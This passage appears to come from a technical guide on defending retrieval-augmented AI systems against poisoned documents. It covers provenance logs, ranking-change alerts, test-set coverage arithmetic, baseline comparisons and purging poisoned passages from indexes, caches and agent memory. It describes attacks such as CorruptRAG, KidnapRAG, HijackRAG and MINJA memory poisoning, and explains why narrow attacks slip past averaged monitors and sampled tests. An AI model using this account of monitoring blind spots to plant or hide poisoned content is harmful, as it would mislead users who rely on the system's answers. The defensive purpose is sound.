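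Version records show what happened to a document before the system retrieved it. Xu and colleagues recommend storing each document's author, source and date, and a history of every change. Eric adds that the operator should know who approved each version and which passages the system made from it. With these records, an investigator can see that someone outside the finance department added E and that nobody reviewed it.

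Records of where a claim came from don't show whether it is true. In the ConfusedPilot demonstration, Eve was an employee who used her own account to save a false report. Her name in the log would help an investigator, but it would not raise an alarm unless the company had a rule about who may publish sales figures.

Xu and colleagues also recommend checking new documents before they enter the corpus. Three of these checks have drawbacks when someone is trying to deceive the system:

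- **Contradictions.** The system compares embeddings to find documents that may conflict, then favours the more trusted source or asks a person. In the expense example, C and E probably have similar embeddings because both state a deadline for travel claims. Similarity can therefore find the pair, but it cannot show which deadline is right.
- **Recency.** The system archives old versions and replaces them with newer ones. CorruptRAG's passages claim to be the newer finding, so a system that judges recency from the text could archive the true document.
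- **Duplicates.** The system removes documents that repeat the same information. This makes the corpus tidier, but in RAG Security Bench, extra passages with the correct answer greatly weakened every attack.

The checks also work only on documents that the operator stores. Xu and colleagues note that running them on web pages and other outside sources that the system consults during a conversation would usually take too long.

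### Alerts on changed search results

A poisoned passage has to enter the top-k retrieved results to affect the model, so an operator can watch for new passages that suddenly rank highly. In *Monitoring Embeddings*, the software vendor Future AGI recommends tracking, among other measures, how far the average embedding has moved since an approved version of the data and the percentage of questions whose top-k documents have changed. The company reports that its most informative alert in 2026 combined changed documents with a fall in answer quality.

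The average embedding is almost useless against a small attack. If the corpus has N passages with average embedding μ, and someone adds a passage with embedding e, the average moves by

‖e − μ‖ / (N + 1).

If all embeddings have length one, adding one passage to a corpus of N passages moves the average embedding by at most 2/(N + 1). In a corpus of 10,000 passages, one poisoned passage therefore moves the average by at most 0.0002, far less than an ordinary day's uploads could.

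A small attack can also go unnoticed in the percentage of changed results. If E affects one of 50,000 common questions, the figure rises by 0.002 percentage points. The operator needs to see which questions had changed results, as well as the total.

That is cheap to calculate, because it does not require the generator. Suppose the operator has saved the embeddings of 50,000 common questions and, for each question x, the score s_k(x) of its k-th best passage. A new passage z enters the top-k for x if

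d(z)·q(x) > s_k(x).

For the expense question, s_k was 0.72 and E scored 0.86, so E would appear on the list of changes. Checking one new passage against every question takes 50,000 inner products, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. The generator then needs to write new answers only for the questions whose results changed. If the system re-ranks its results, the operator would have to include that step in the check.

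This check would detect CorruptRAG's single passage, which many detectors miss because they look for groups of passages. It would be less useful against KidnapRAG, which leads an agent to search for invented subjects that no saved question mentions. It would also miss a trigger that appears in none of the saved questions.

Most changes in ranking are legitimate. If employees add 200 passages a day and each enters the top-k for ten saved questions, the operator has 2,000 changes to review every day. The finance department might really shorten the deadline to 10 days, and its announcement would rank first, displace C and change the answer just as E did. To tell a real announcement from a passage like E, someone has to check who wrote it or ask the finance department.

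### Fixed test questions

Operators can keep a set of questions with known answers and rerun it whenever the documents change. Xu and colleagues recommend testing individual parts first, such as the embedding model, then retrieval, then the whole system. For the tax assistant, they collected questions and certified replies from the national tax office's public forum and added cases from the company's experts.

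Their framework starts these tests after a change to the system's components or a shift in the overall distribution of the data. One poisoned document causes neither, so the operator would need to run the tests after every update to the corpus. Answers can also vary between runs even if nothing has changed. Xu and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds (the starting values for random choices) to make results easier to compare.

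The main weakness is coverage. Suppose users commonly ask 50,000 different questions and the operator picks 500 of them at random for the test set. The chance that it includes one particular target is

500 / 50,000 = 1%.

Suppose an operator tests a system on a set of 500 questions, and it normally answers 450 correctly, for a score of 90%. If an attack targets one question, there is a 99% chance that the question is not in the set and the score stays at 90%. If the question is in the set, the score falls only to 89.8%, which the operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The operator also can't expect the attack to damage other answers, since HijackRAG's passages had no effect on untargeted questions in its designers' tests.

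A broader attack is easier to catch. If it changes the answers to m of the 50,000 questions, the chance that the test set includes at least one of those questions is about 1 − 0.99ᵐ.

| Questions affected by the attack | Chance that the test set includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Rerunning the same 500 questions leaves these odds unchanged. Drawing a new random sample each week would give a 41% chance of testing one particular target within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), but the false answer could mislead users for months before it was tested. It is better to include every question where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, such as those about payments, access rights or medication, and sample the rest.

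Xu and colleagues suggest checking automatically whether the test set still resembles what users ask. For example, the operator could expand the test set when fewer than 85% of recent questions are sufficiently similar to a test question. This helps when users turn to a new subject, but it does not solve the problem of narrow attacks. A test question about filling in the expense form may be similar enough to cover a user's question about the deadline, yet E would change only the answer about the deadline.

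The operator should review each changed answer as well as the average score. One way to do this is through what Xu and colleagues call shadow testing, which runs a new version of the system beside the current one without affecting users. Before releasing a corpus update, the operator could send the same questions to the old and new versions of the corpus and compare the answers. This doesn't require a list of correct answers, because a change from "60 days" to "10 days" is visible without one. However, it delays new information, which may be unacceptable for news or urgent safety notices.

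### Comparing answers with and without retrieval

An operator can also ask the generator a question without any documents and compare its answer with the full system's. An and colleagues used this method to measure the effect of ordinary documents, and it could also show that retrieval has changed an answer about a public fact.

But retrieval is meant to change answers, so many of the differences would be corrections. The method is even weaker for private facts. Without retrieval, the expense assistant can't know the deadline, so the operator can't use its answer to check "10 days".

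In that case, the operator can learn more by comparing against the previous version of the corpus instead, or against the current version with only the new passage removed. In the expense example, either would bring C back into the top three and probably restore the answer "60 days". The second comparison also shows that E caused the change.

Random documents like those Indira Saravanan and Fraser used could serve as another control. If an assistant becomes less safe with any long document in its prompt, the cause may be the prompt's length or instructions. If it becomes less safe only with documents on a certain subject, the operator should examine those documents more closely.

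The comparison should include refusals, because a blocker document may leave no false claim to find. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to separate refusals on safety grounds from replies that the documents lacked the information. The model's labels agreed with people's in 85% of cases. If the assistant suddenly gives more missing-information replies to a question it used to answer, a blocker may have entered the corpus, or someone may have deleted the document with the answer. The retrieval log would help distinguish the two.

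None of these comparisons can detect an attack that was already present when the operator recorded the baseline, because the old and new answers would both be wrong.

### User reports

Users sometimes recognize wrong answers that automated tests miss. In one of Xu and colleagues' scenarios for the tax assistant, a rise in low ratings for answers about small-business deductions triggers an alert. In another, a tax professional challenges an answer, and the system records the complaint and sends the case to tax experts.

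Grouping ratings by topic makes a narrow problem easier to see. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions a day and normally give 2% of the answers a low rating. If all five people who ask about expense deadlines give a low rating, the overall rate rises only to about 2.5%, while the rate for that topic reaches 100%. This works only if employees realise that the deadline they were given is wrong.

Attackers can also exploit user reports. In a third scenario, the tax assistant stores a user's correction in its memory and applies it to similar cases later. A false correction could then mislead other users, much as MINJA's planted records do. Having an expert review corrections before the system stores them would reduce this risk. Expert review also prevents an honest but mistaken report from removing a true passage.

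### Removing every copy

After an operator confirms that a passage is poisoned, deleting the original document may not stop the attack, because the system may still hold the passage in its index, saved search results, a backup or an agent's memory.

Eric demonstrated the problem with a fictional refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days, and an unapproved edit changed this to 180. Eric kept the official record of the policy separate from the copy that the system searched, and ran five queries in each of four states.

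| State | Current official version | Version in the searchable copy | Queries that retrieved the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| After the edit entered the system | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| After withdrawal of the edit | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| After rebuilding the searchable copy | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator who checked the official record would conclude that the problem was over, but every query still retrieved the false policy. The system had only one document and returned one result per search, so this outcome follows from its design. The test shows how a stale copy causes harm, but not how often this happens in commercial products. In the tests on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the delay was short, but a failed update or a long-lived cache could make it much longer.

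Some systems save time by storing the answer to a common question and returning it without searching again. This cache can preserve a false answer even after the operator rebuilds the index, so the operator also has to clear the stored answers, any saved search results and any duplicate indexes.

Memory is harder to clean. If the expense assistant has saved a note giving a 10-day deadline for claims, the note may not mention E or repeat its wording. The operator can use the retrieval log to find every session in which the assistant read E, then inspect the notes it wrote in those sessions. The assistant may have read those notes in later sessions and written new ones from them, as often happened in the MemoryDojo tests, so the operator has to trace the notes from one session to the next.

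A full recovery could proceed as follows:

1. Block the passage from reaching the generator. Xu and colleagues describe filters between retrieval and generation that can do this before the operator has cleaned the index.
2. Save the passage, its history and the relevant logs as evidence, somewhere the assistant cannot search.
3. Withdraw the false document and restore the last approved version.
4. Rebuild the affected passages and embeddings, and clear the caches and other copies.
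5. Find and remove notes in memory that came from the passage.
6. Ask the affected questions again in the same way that users do, and check both the retrieved passages and the answers.
7. Use the log to contact people who received the false answer, since they may have acted on it or copied it into another document.

Restoring an old backup of the whole corpus is simpler, but it also removes genuine updates made since that backup. If E entered on 3 March and the operator found it on 12 March, restoring the copy from 2 March would remove ten days of updates. This may still be safer if the operator does not know how many documents the attacker changed. The operator also has to remove E from any backups made after 2 March, or a later restoration could bring it back.

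If the attacker has tampered with the retriever, the operator has to replace it, re-embed the corpus, and recalculate the saved question embeddings and scores used for the ranking alerts.
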